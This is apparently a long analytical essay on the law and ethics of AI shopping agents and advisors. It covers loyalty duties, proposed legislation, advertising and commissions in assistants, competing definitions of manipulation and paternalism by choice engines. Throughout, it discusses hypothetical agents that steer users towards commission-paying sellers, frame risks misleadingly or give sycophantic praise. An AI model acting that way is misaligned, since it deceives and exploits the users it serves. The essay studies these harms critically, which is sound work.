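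Marks argues that courts can recognise a duty of loyalty now, without legislation, because they have long examined the facts of new situations to find fiduciary relationships. Genasci Smith and colleagues disagree, at least about the law of agency, which requires the principal (the person being served) to control the agent's actions. They expect that a duty of loyalty will need a statute or regulation, because users have little direct control over a developer or deployer. Both sides can be right, because agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship and Marks relies on a more general test. But a court can apply that test only if someone sues, and a user who overpaid by $25 almost certainly won't, though a family that lost its savings on an AI advisor's recommendation might.

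### Who would owe the duty, and who could enforce it

The HAI brief proposes a federal statute that would make developers and deployers fiduciaries when an agent acts with delegated authority, and only within the delegated task. Its model is a 1974 law on US employee benefit plans, which treats a company as a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. Developers and deployers would have to

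- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees;
- keep the agent from steering users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
- use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

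The second obligation is narrower than a typical duty of loyalty. The buyer who paid $450 for the chair spent about 6 per cent more than necessary, and a provider would argue that this is not material. The brief would also start with regulated fields such as health care and finance, so it would not cover purchases like the chair at first, although many of its own examples come from shopping and travel. The proposal does not cover chatbots that only make recommendations.

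The AI AGENT Act, a bill before Congress, starts with shopping. The office of Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a discussion draft in June 2026. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The June draft would let people appoint a "custodial user agent" to act for them on any platform with more than 50 million US customers. The agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC. The agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause the user foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would also have to act with ordinary prudence and keep real-time records that the user could inspect. Neither a contract nor "any form of user consent"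 could waive these duties. The agent in the disclosed deal therefore could not excuse its choice by pointing to the user's approval, although it could under Article 26.

The draft has some gaps. The self-dealing clause refers to benefits for the agent, which is software and cannot benefit from anything, so a provider could argue that its own $18 commission is not covered. The rules on foreseeable harm and reasonable expectations would probably still apply. The draft also attributes an agent's breaches to its provider only when they form "a pattern or practice", so a single bad purchase might have no consequences unless the provider had failed to take reasonable precautions. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill does not address agents that operate a user's browser as if they were the user. Muse and Perplexity's Comet can both do this.

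The FTC would enforce the duty and could remove a disloyal provider from the register. It would treat each affected user as a separate violation, and a company that knowingly breaks an FTC rule can owe more than $50,000 per violation. A provider that steered a thousand users could therefore owe $50 million in penalties, even for a first breach. Users could complain to the agency, but the draft gives them no right to sue. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, worries about giving so much power to one agency after the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire its commissioners. An administration could use registration to favour or punish particular companies.

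Private lawsuits would be a poor substitute because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, steering is invisible by design and usually causes each victim only a small loss. They want Congress to require companies to tell the FTC about serious incidents, including financial damage and major departures from a user's instructions. They would also make registration depend on meeting federal technical standards for verifying an agent's identity and authority.

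| Proposal | Who owes the duty | To whom | Fields | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers | Users who delegate a task, within that task | Health care and finance first | A new statute, with federal oversight alongside any private lawsuits |
| Office of Senator Mark Warner (June draft) | Agents, with their providers answerable for patterns of breaches | Users who authorise an agent on a large platform | Online services, including shopping, social media and personal finance | FTC penalties and removal from the register |
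| Marks | The deployer | Users whose trust the system cultivated | Any field where the system takes on an advisory or similar role | Lawsuits under existing common law |
| Lange | Whoever controls training, monitoring or changes to the system | People who use an assistant over a long period | Advice, tutoring, companionship and other extended uses | Changes inside the company and independent review |

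Lange's paper is about ethics and does not propose a statute. He wants companies to separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant treats users, and to let outsiders review how they train it. He doubts that these measures will be enough. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but the developer of a commercial assistant may train the model partly to meet an engagement target. If developers cannot separate that target from the assistant's advice, his rule would require them to stop training on it.

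Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses agency law mainly to explain why the problem is difficult. People normally keep human agents loyal by rewarding good work, watching what they do and penalising disloyalty. Kolt argues that these methods may not work for software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, including ways to see what agents are doing and rules on who is liable. Goodman, discussing his work, notes that an agent's honest mistake about what a user wants may be hard to distinguish from self-dealing. Companies, unlike software, respond to fines and lost income, which is a good reason to place the duty on them.

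It is less obvious which company should owe the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* objects that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an agent's behaviour, while agency law assumes one agent and one principal. Marks holds the deployer responsible because it put the system in front of the user. Lange divides the duties according to control, so a developer that trained a model to flatter would be responsible for the flattery, and a bank that told the same model to promote its own funds would be responsible for the promotion. His approach is fairer but would be harder for users to apply, since someone who received bad advice seldom knows which company caused it. A statute could let the user claim against the provider and leave the companies to divide the cost.

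### Removing the conflict

Legislators could also forbid the payments that make disloyalty profitable. The UK did this for retail investment advice at the end of 2012, when it banned commissions from the companies whose products advisers recommended. Marks's bar on kickbacks would have a similar effect on AI advisors. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act does not ban commissions by name, but it prohibits selling a user's data or using it for advertising or profiling, and expressly allows providers to charge users a fee. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees.

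A ban on commissions, like a duty to disclose them, is easier to police than a duty to give loyal advice, but it could leave people who make few purchases worse off. A milder rule would require the provider to pass every commission on to the user. Suppose the $450 seller pays an $18 commission. After the refund the chair costs $432, still more than $425, and the provider gains nothing by choosing it. If the commission were $30, the chair would cost $420 and be the better offer. Under this rule, the provider would need to earn its money elsewhere.

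Neither rule covers a company that sells the goods itself. Amazon profits when its assistant recommends an Amazon product, even without a commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that Amazon doesn't tell users how the assistant weighs its own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertisers affect the results. Subscriptions also create a conflict, because a provider that depends on renewals gains when users come back, and people may come back to an assistant that praises their choices.

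Supporters of independent agents want users to be able to bring an advisor that has no stake in the sale. Under the AI AGENT Act, Amazon would have to admit a customer's chosen agent on fair terms, and its own Alexa would have to serve the interests of customers who used it instead. Goodman compares this to a 1968 decision that forced the US telephone monopoly to let customers connect their own devices to its network. The June draft also covers people who run an agent for themselves, with no outside provider to collect a commission, although few people have the skill to do so. For everyone else, an agent that is independent of the shop may still have a stake in the sale. Muse is independent of most shops, but Meta still plans to charge those shops a fee. Consumer Reports and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab are therefore studying trustmarks, labels that would help people recognise a loyal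 agent.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising has already reached ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test adverts there for US adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid one. It promised to label adverts and keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, to prevent them from influencing those answers, and not to sell users' data to advertisers. It also said it would keep adverts away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Microsoft has put adverts in Copilot, and Google has put them in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of adverts and its answers free of advertisers' influence.

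Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations away from advertising, but in December 2025 it began using what people tell its older assistant, Meta AI, to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. A strict duty of confidentiality would forbid that use even if no adverts appeared in the chat.

Keeping adverts separate from answers protects users if the provider does it. A user who reads an honest recommendation of the $425 chair beside a labelled advert for the $450 one can ignore the advert. But this works only when a person is looking at the screen. When an agent buys alone, no one sees the advert, so a seller has little reason to pay unless the payment affects what the agent chooses. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers to try to influence agents directly as human attention becomes less valuable to them. A promise about where adverts appear on a page would then do very little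 to protect the user.

A provider that broke its promise while still advertising it would probably be deceiving consumers under existing law. But it could lawfully drop the promise by announcing a new policy to people who have already taught the assistant their tastes and connected their accounts. The AI AGENT Act's rule against waivers would prevent new terms of service from releasing an agent from its duties to the user.

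## Can manipulation by a helpful assistant be defined?

Bans on manipulation depend on what the word means, unlike a duty of loyalty, which depends on whom an agent served. The legislation leaves "manipulation" undefined, and philosophers have disputed its definition for decades. It is even harder to define for advisors, because a good advisor does much of what a manipulator does. A good doctor knows that a patient dreads hospitals, decides which facts to mention first and hopes to change the patient's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon whose patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that it has a 90 per cent survival rate than if they hear that it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. The figures are equivalent, but the surgeon has to put one of them first.

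Deliberate framing isn't necessarily innocent just because some framing is inevitable. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man on a crowded underground train. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, an assistant has to list some chair first, but that doesn't mean the provider may choose whichever order earns the most.

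The encyclopedia also lists ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation. In one, the manipulator draws someone's attention to the part of a choice they fear, then heightens the fear until they change their mind. The tailored framing fits this description closely, but an honest warning might fit it too. The same advisor often uses both honest persuasion and manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies.

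### Influence the user does not notice

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, since people cannot resist or consent to an influence they haven't noticed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies a similar definition to AI, under which a system manipulates users if it covertly steers them towards an objective that is hidden from them.

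But some manipulation is obvious to the person being manipulated. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows the case of a father who doesn't want his adult daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. She may know what he is doing. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketing expert approaching her 30th birthday sees more and more adverts for baby products. She understands the targeting and the profit motive, yet she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

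Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, this salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, although he did what he does to less alert customers. Governments might then conclude that they should educate buyers and leave sellers alone.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, defend a role for covertness in defining manipulation. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not, so no influence that people know about counts as manipulation. The marketing expert is a problem for this reply because she never accepted the influence and nobody forced her to do anything.

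The definition may also cover too much when applied to AI. Users may not know how a developer trained the model or why it gave a particular answer. Even the developer can't fully explain why the model worded a warning as it did, so the reasons behind honest advice are partly hidden too. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify, for every context, which kinds of ignorance matter. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes counterproductive proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

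### Influence that leaves no room for reflection

Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) drops the requirement that the influence be hidden. Sunstein calls a statement or action manipulative if it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. The father's guilt trip counts under this definition because it appeals to his daughter's feelings and gives her little to think about. Sunstein objects to manipulation partly because it affronts people's dignity and partly because the resulting choices may benefit the manipulator instead of the person choosing.

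However, plenty of innocent influence doesn't engage reflection either. Someone who shouts "Stop!" at a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus wants an immediate reaction. Smokers may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets, but few people would call the pictures manipulative.

Sunstein can reply that these influences engage reflection *sufficiently* for the circumstances. But the definition then depends mostly on what counts as sufficient, and Klenk points out that deciding this requires a prior theory of which influences are appropriate. The test is especially hard to apply to personal advisors because people often use them to avoid deliberating. A user who asks an agent to reorder printer ink, for example, doesn't want to reflect on the purchase. Perhaps the fair standard is whether the agent engages users on the questions they meant to decide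 themselves, but users seldom list those questions in advance.

Under this definition, it is also unclear whether the tailored framing is manipulation. The agent shows the user both offers and supplies true facts about the cheaper shop, so the user has plenty to reflect on. But the agent chose those facts to lead the user to one conclusion.

### Tricks and mistakes

Robert Noggle's 1996 account addresses that problem more directly. In his view, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy, is the standard example. The tailored framing would count as manipulation if it made the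 user more afraid of the cheaper shop than the evidence justified, even though every sentence was true.

Somebody has to decide how much fear the evidence justifies. Werner explains in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* that Noggle uses the norms the influencer endorses. On this view, an adviser who recommends a worthless back cushion but sincerely believes in it is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, under which the adviser's sincerity would not settle the matter. The objective standard is more practical for software, because it is unclear what it would mean for a shopping agent to endorse a norm about fear, and proving in court that it did would be even harder.

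Pressure creates a different difficulty. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't trick the parent, who knows what the teenager wants and may give in while still believing that the old phone is fine. An agent could do the same by offering a warranty for the sixth time. Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and later writing that both trickery and pressure work by getting people to make mistakes. The person who gives in to nagging makes the mistake of acting against their own better judgement.

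This covers more cases, but perhaps not all. Buying a $25 warranty may be quite sensible if it is the only way to end an hour of nagging. The buyer has made no mistake, yet the nagging still looks manipulative.

### Indifference to the user's reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. An attempt to get someone to do, think or feel something is manipulative if the manipulator disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Roughly, the manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed no such reasons.

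Suppose an agent calls a chair excellent because users like to hear it, and would have done so regardless of the reviews. The praise may be true, but its truth played no part in the agent's decision to give it. The definition covers both open and hidden influence, and it does not require the manipulator to expect or want the other person to make a mistake.

Klenk's definition also covers a lot of ordinary kindness. A friend who tells a joke to cheer somebody up doesn't care whether the joke reveals a reason to be cheerful. Klenk accepts that parents of small children often manipulate them, and that officials who design nudges manipulate people when they care about people's reasons but not about revealing them. He keeps the definition morally neutral and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. His position is consistent, but a ban that used his definition would prohibit far too much.

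Klenk's condition may also have a gap in the opposite direction, because it covers reasons for doing what the manipulator wants but not reasons against it. An agent might always insist on giving true and relevant reasons, but only those that favour the shop paying its provider. It would not be indifferent to whether users see reasons to buy there, but it would never mention that the other shop is cheaper. A definition suitable for advisors would have to cover reasons on both sides, because users expect an advisor, unlike a sales brochure, to give both.

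### When nobody meant to manipulate

Most philosophical definitions of manipulation assume a manipulator with a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that sell the most. The resulting website could have features that anyone would call manipulative if a human designer had chosen them. Some philosophers would therefore drop the requirement of intent, while others would keep it and say the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense.

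Marcia Baron's work on human manipulators offers a compromise. She argues that a person can manipulate by intending a result while being reckless about how they get it. A provider that rewarded an assistant for sales and never checked how the assistant made them would fit this description.

Carroll and colleagues separate the problem into four dimensions, which a definition might include or leave out.

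An **incentive** exists if influencing people would increase the reward that a system receives in training. A diagram can represent this with arrows leading from the system's action to its reward. If any route along the arrows passes through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. In the tailored framing, a route could run from the warning to the user's fear, then to the purchase and the reward. Rewarding the agent only for accurate descriptions of both shops would remove that route. The period over which the developer measures the reward also matters. A system can't make someone dependent on it in one reply, but it might do so over many replies if training rewarded a year of continued use.

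An incentive to manipulate is not proof of manipulation, because the system may never have learned to act on it. **Intent** would distinguish a system that reliably acts on the incentive from one that produces a manipulative reply by chance. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if its behaviour can be understood as involving "a reasoning or planning process" about how that behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness or human-like thought. One test for it is whether the system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose warnings about fraud stopped producing sales and the agent, after further training, stopped giving them, although the cheap shops were as risky as before. That would suggest that the agent had given the warnings to produce sales, not to protect users.

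**Covertness** is the extent to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable because they may misunderstand the system or tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. One definition of **harm** counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it, but applying this definition requires a view of what would have happened otherwise and of what makes someone better off. Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable tools for measuring it, and they do not combine the four concepts into a definition of their own.

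Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, leaves intent out altogether. She argues that many people shape an AI system, from those who collect the data to those who deploy it, so manipulative effects can arise without any of them wanting such effects. Her definition covers subtle and covert influence on users' thoughts, decisions or beliefs without their full awareness. She gives it six elements:

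- the user's beliefs, decisions or behaviour change;
- the change comes mainly from interacting with an AI system;
- the user lacks full awareness of the influence or has not given informed consent to it;
- the influence works through subtle mechanisms, such as cognitive biases, emotional responses or personalisation;
- the influence may build up over repeated conversations;
- the system can influence many people at once.

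The last two elements explain why AI manipulation could be serious, but they don't help to identify it, since honest advice can also build up over time and reach millions of people. The definition therefore depends mostly on "full awareness", which hardly anyone has when they get advice. If an assistant knows that a user responds well to personal examples and uses one to explain a mortgage, that probably counts as manipulation under this definition.

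El-Sayed and colleagues also omit intent but describe the method more narrowly. They call an AI output manipulative if it is likely to shape what users do, believe or prefer, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to undermine the quality or independence of users' decisions. Although Susser co-wrote the paper, this definition does not require the influence to be hidden. It is more practical than the older ones because an examiner can start with the output and assess its likely effects. But the examiner must still decide when appealing to a mental shortcut undermines a decision and when it helps.

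Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would have the law judge AI by objective standards instead of intent. Courts already do something similar in negligence cases, where they compare a driver's conduct with that of a reasonably careful driver and don't need to know what the driver was thinking. A court could likewise ask whether a reasonably careful advisor, with the same reviews and the same knowledge of the user, would have emphasised the risk of fraud so heavily. The court would not have to decide whether software has intentions, but it would still have to decide what a careful advisor would do. The proposal therefore changes who is judged and by what standard, but it doesn't define manipulation.

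### When advice changes what people want

So far the user's aims have stayed fixed. Advice can also change them, which makes it unclear whose judgement should count. Suppose the healthier chair from the earlier example costs $450 and scores 7 for back support, while an otherwise identical $425 chair scores 5. The healthier chair is worth the extra $25 only if the user values each point of support at more than $12.50.

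At first the user values a point at $10. The extra support is worth $20 to them and costs $25, so the more expensive chair would leave them $5 worse off. Over several weeks the assistant often brings up back pain, and the user comes to value a point at $20. The extra support is now worth $40 to them, so they buy the more expensive chair, end up $15 better off, and are delighted with it.

The assistant steered the user badly if we judge it by the user's **prior aims**. An advantage of this standard is that the assistant could not have produced aims the user held before their first conversation. But education can also count as bad steering under this standard. The user may always have wanted to avoid back pain without knowing how much eight hours a day in a bad chair could contribute to it. In that case, their deeper aim never changed, and the assistant helped them pursue it. The distinction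 between learning about an aim and acquiring a new one works reasonably well for chairs, but less well when someone asks whether to have children, because the answer may change what they care about most.

**Later endorsement** judges a change by whether the user approves of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users this, though they note that it is disputed whether a person's earlier and later selves can be compared. The test allows for personal growth, but an advisor that can push the value of a point above $12.50 can also produce the approval that justifies the sale. A company judged only by this test would have a reason to make users content with whatever it had changed in them, and sycophancy would help.

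**Informed endorsement** also requires the user to approve of the change after learning how it came about, including who gained from it and what the assistant left out. Suppose the user learns that a chair manufacturer paid for the reminders about back pain, and that the assistant left out evidence that regular breaks help as much as a better chair. If they now value a point at $18, the extra support is worth $36 and the purchase is still worth making, but if they value a point at $11, the extra support is worth $22 and the purchase is no longer worth making.

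This is the best of the three tests, because approval that depends on ignorance is weak evidence that a choice is the user's own. It is imperfect because the assistant has already changed the person who answers, and the wording of the explanation can influence them further. Providers have an interest in that wording, so a regulator could have an independent body write the explanation, show it to a random half of a group of users, and compare how many in each half still approve of their purchases. A large gap would be good evidence that approval had depended on what people didn't know.

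People's aims also change without an assistant. If the user would have come to value a point at $13 within a year just by getting older, the more expensive chair would have become the better choice by $1 anyway. Carroll and colleagues discuss methods that estimate such "natural shifts" and compare them with what happens when people use a system. But the comparison depends on whether the user would otherwise have asked a rival assistant, a furniture salesman or nobody. Natural shifts are also not always good, since people can become more prejudiced or fearful on their own.

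Another option is to ask people beforehand how they want to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a social network could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. Similarly, a user could ask an assistant to make them care more about their health, and would then have little reason to object to reminders. However, providers may earn less if they respect users' answers, and people can't give instructions about changes they haven't imagined.

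None of these tests alone defines manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has freely decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, so a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend's influence serves her earlier aim, and she may well endorse it later with full knowledge, but it is still manipulation. Endorsement bears more on whether the influence was justified than on whether it was manipulative.

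### How the definitions divide the chair purchases

The table applies the definitions to the original $450 purchase and its four variants. It assumes that the user approves each purchase after seeing what the agent chooses to show. It also treats the agent as "knowing" whatever it had on record, and leaves aside whether software can have intentions.

| Definition | The $450 purchase | The disclosed deal | The tailored framing | The healthier item | The praised choice |
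|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes | Probably not, as the user knows about the payment | Yes, unless the user can tell why the agent stressed fraud | Yes, as the agent's reason is hidden | Yes, as the user cannot tell that the praise is unearned |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Yes | Unclear: the user can weigh the conflict of interest but not the price | Unclear | Probably | Probably |
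| Trickery (Noggle) | Yes, if the user takes it for the best offer | Only if the user still takes it for the best offer | Only if the fear exceeds the evidence | Probably not | Yes |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the agent would have given the warning about a safe shop too | Yes, as the agent does not reveal the reason | Yes |
| Influence without full awareness (Cheong) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
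| Exploiting biases or misrepresenting (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Yes, if silence about the $425 offer misleads | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | Yes |

All six definitions cover, or probably cover, the original purchase and the praised choice. In both cases, the user's approval is based on a misunderstanding that the agent could have corrected. Legislators can prohibit both without settling the philosophical dispute.

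The definitions disagree about the other three cases for different reasons. In the disclosed deal, they differ on whether knowing about the payment is enough when the user doesn't know about the cheaper offer. Whether the tailored framing is manipulative depends on facts outside the conversation, mainly how risky the cheaper shop is. The healthier item is manipulation under definitions that include unexplained steering, but not under those that require a defect in the user's resulting beliefs or feelings.

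Most of the definitions don't apply if the agent buys the chair without consulting the user, because the user makes no decision about the chair that the agent could distort. At most, the provider manipulated the earlier decision to delegate by letting the user think that the agent would look for the best price. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system may have coercive power over people who rely on it if it hides some options from them. But "coercion" is an odd word for a purchase that the buyer never noticed, and the natural complaint is disloyalty. A ban on manipulation will therefore cover a smaller share of what can go wrong as people delegate more.

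### What a regulator could observe

A law doesn't need a definition that fits every case. Shlomo Cohen argues that no such definition exists, because manipulation is a cluster of features that different kinds of influence have to different degrees. Sunstein, who has since proposed a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate. A regulator should ask which definition it can apply without having to know what a person or an AI was thinking.

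A regulator using the hidden-influence definition would need evidence of what users understood, and one using Sunstein's would have to judge how much reflection was enough. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures changes in belief, which show that a system influenced people but not that it manipulated them, since good advice changes beliefs too. Cheong's definition avoids the question of intent, but it covers all five cases and so does little to help a regulator choose between them.

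Klenk's definition depends partly on what the manipulator would have done in other circumstances, which is unusually easy to find out for an AI system. A regulator with access to an assistant can repeat almost the same conversation a thousand times, changing one fact at a time, with no memory carried over between conversations, which nobody can do with a human salesman. This is a reason to consider the definition even though it looks the least promising at first, because it concerns what the manipulator cares about.

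To examine the praised choice, for instance, it could give the assistant the same request with good reviews of the chair in half the trials and poor ones in the other half. Suppose the assistant calls the chair excellent in 94 per cent of trials with good reviews and 90 per cent of those with poor ones. If a user thought beforehand that good and bad chairs were equally common, hearing the praise should raise their confidence that this one is good from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent:

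0.94 / (0.94 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

If the assistant had praised only 10 per cent of the badly reviewed chairs, the same praise would justify about 90 per cent confidence. The first assistant sounds just as sure as the second, but its praise provides almost no information about the chair.

To test the tailored framing, the regulator could change the cheaper shop to a long-established one with excellent reviews. An honest assistant should then drop its warning. It should also warn against the more expensive shop when that shop is the risky one. Testing for reasons on both sides closes the gap in Klenk's definition. An assistant whose warnings depend on the commission rather than the risk would fail, whatever its developer intended and even if every sentence was true. This is an objective standard of the kind Ayres and Balkin favour, and it is easier for the regulator to apply than deciding how frightened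 a particular buyer ought to be.

The standard works best where the relevant reasons are facts that an examiner can vary, such as reviews, prices and fraud records. It would largely not cover advice about divorce, because an examiner can't vary the merits of a marriage in the same way. It would also need to exclude harmless influence, such as a joke that cheers somebody up. The simplest way to do this is to apply the standard only to advice that users are likely to act on and that would leave them worse off in some way.

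Choosing the healthier item would still count as manipulation under Klenk's definition, because the agent had a good reason but did not disclose it. The provider could fix this by having the agent explain, in one sentence, that it chose the more expensive chair for its back support and that a cheaper one was available. The user could then decide whether the agent should take their back into account.

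## May an assistant steer people for their own good?

An agent that explains why it picked the healthier chair hides nothing, but it has still tried to improve its user's life in a way they never asked for. Philosophers call this paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good, whether or not they want the help. Doctors, parents and governments all do it sometimes, and few people object to every case. AI advisors raise new questions about when it is acceptable, because they may know a user's habits better than the user does, and because one company's idea of a good life can shape the advice a billion people get.

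### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein, the Harvard law professor who popularised nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, defends a mild form of paternalism by AI. In *Brave New World?* (2024), he proposes "choice engines", which ask people about their situation and preferences and then recommend one or more options. The law could authorise or even require them. He thinks people often choose badly by their own standards, partly because they lack information and partly because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present.

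The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* reports Sunstein's example of people who would rather have $10 today than $20 in a month. A common model of present bias multiplies every future benefit by a number below 1. If that number is 0.4, $20 in a month feels like $8, so the person takes the $10. But if the choice is between $10 in a year and $20 in a year and a month, they feel like $4 and $8, and the person prefers to wait for the $20. When the year is up, the person switches to wanting the $10. This reversal is a reason to call the impatience a mistake and not just a taste. The argument also assumes that people ought to care about their future selves. Sunstein accepts this but admits that philosophers dispute it.

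One study Sunstein cites found that car buyers would pay only 16 to 39 cents more for a car to save a dollar in future fuel costs, discounted at 4 per cent a year. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another but saves $3,000 in discounted fuel costs. The most short-sighted of these buyers would value the saving at $480 and turn down a net gain of $2,200. A choice engine could show them the $3,000 saving or rank the efficient car first, and they could still buy the other one. Sunstein acknowledges that other studies found buyers quite attentive to fuel costs, so an engine shouldn't treat every purchase of a less efficient car as a mistake.

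Personalisation matters to his case because interventions that treat everyone alike often affect the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than those who struggle with it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have a similar problem, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. A personalised engine could warn only the people whom a warning would help.

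Choice engines can be more or less paternalistic. For a retirement plan, an engine might only offer a menu, or it might enrol workers in the plan that seems to suit them and let them opt out. A moderately paternalistic engine would make high-fee plans harder to choose, through steps such as extra clicks and an "are you sure?" message. A highly paternalistic one would forbid every plan but its own choice. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, but he treats it as a presumption that serious harm can outweigh.

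Sunstein also gives reasons to distrust choice engines. An engine that relies on a few facts, such as age and income, may be as crude as a label. Language models show some human biases and may have others that nobody has named. Worst of all, the designers may want users' money, and an engine that can correct a bias can also exploit it. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it listed ten techniques, including quoting the monthly payment instead of the full price, and added ethical remarks that a seller could ignore. He suggests that the law restrict hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than an alternative in some way and better in none. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) repeats the case for choice engines but warns that illiberal AI is already "in place".

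### Hypernudging

The legal scholar Karen Yeung is much more critical of personalised nudges in *‘Hypernudge’* (2016). She compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. The hump never changes and slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route, tracks whether the driver takes it, and adjusts its next suggestion to the driver's position and the traffic. Yeung calls this kind of continuous, personalised nudge a hypernudge.

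A hypernudge improves through feedback. Suppose an assistant is meant to help a user eat better. It learns that the user ignores medical warnings but responds to mentions of their grandchildren, so it mentions them late in the evening, when the user tends to snack. The user sees only a kind remark. The provider can keep what the assistant has learned for other purposes and try the same approach on similar users. Yeung argues that nudges which deliberately exploit such weaknesses disrespect people, even for a good purpose, because they bypass people's ability to reason about their own affairs. She also does not think that notice and consent solve the problem.

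Her comparison also shows that it matters a great deal who chose the aim. A driver using Google Maps wants to arrive quickly, so following its directions takes away little of their autonomy. Yeung also discusses an experiment in which Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether other people's emotions would affect what they posted. Those users had not chosen the experiment's aim. The assistant that mentions the grandchildren falls between the two. If the user had asked for help with late-night snacking, the remark would serve their aim, though they might still object to the method.

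### Losing practice at choosing

Sunstein's defence relies heavily on the user's freedom to reject a recommendation. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI*, argues that this freedom loses its value if people stop using their judgement. It borrows from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who lets an engine choose one car loses almost nothing, but after ten years of letting it choose their cars, investments and jobs, they may no longer know when to say no, even though they still can. A dishonest engine could also exploit them easily, because they would be in the habit of deferring.

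The essay cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop, so the design of the help seems to matter as much as the amount. The experiment tested how students learn mathematics, though, and choosing a career may be different. People also have limited attention, and someone who delegates the choice of broadband provider may think harder about whether to move house.

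The Cosmos Institute raises a second objection, which is harder to remove through better design. Choice engines steer people towards what they would choose if they had enough information and no biases, and somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. A person who spends a bonus on a holiday may be short-sighted, or may value time with a dying parent more than a larger pension. An engine that treats the holiday as a mistake has replaced the person's standard with its own. As the person gets used to its advice, their wishes may come to match its recommendations, which makes the engine look accurate.

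A financial adviser with a mistaken idea of welfare misleads a few hundred clients, and their neighbours may have a better adviser. If ChatGPT wrongly treated generosity to relatives as poor self-control in 2 per cent of its 1.2 billion weekly users, 24 million people would get the same bad advice. Personalisation does not prevent this, because an assistant can tailor its answers to each user and still apply the same idea of welfare to all of them. An error repeated on this scale is easier to find and correct, however, if outsiders can examine the advice.

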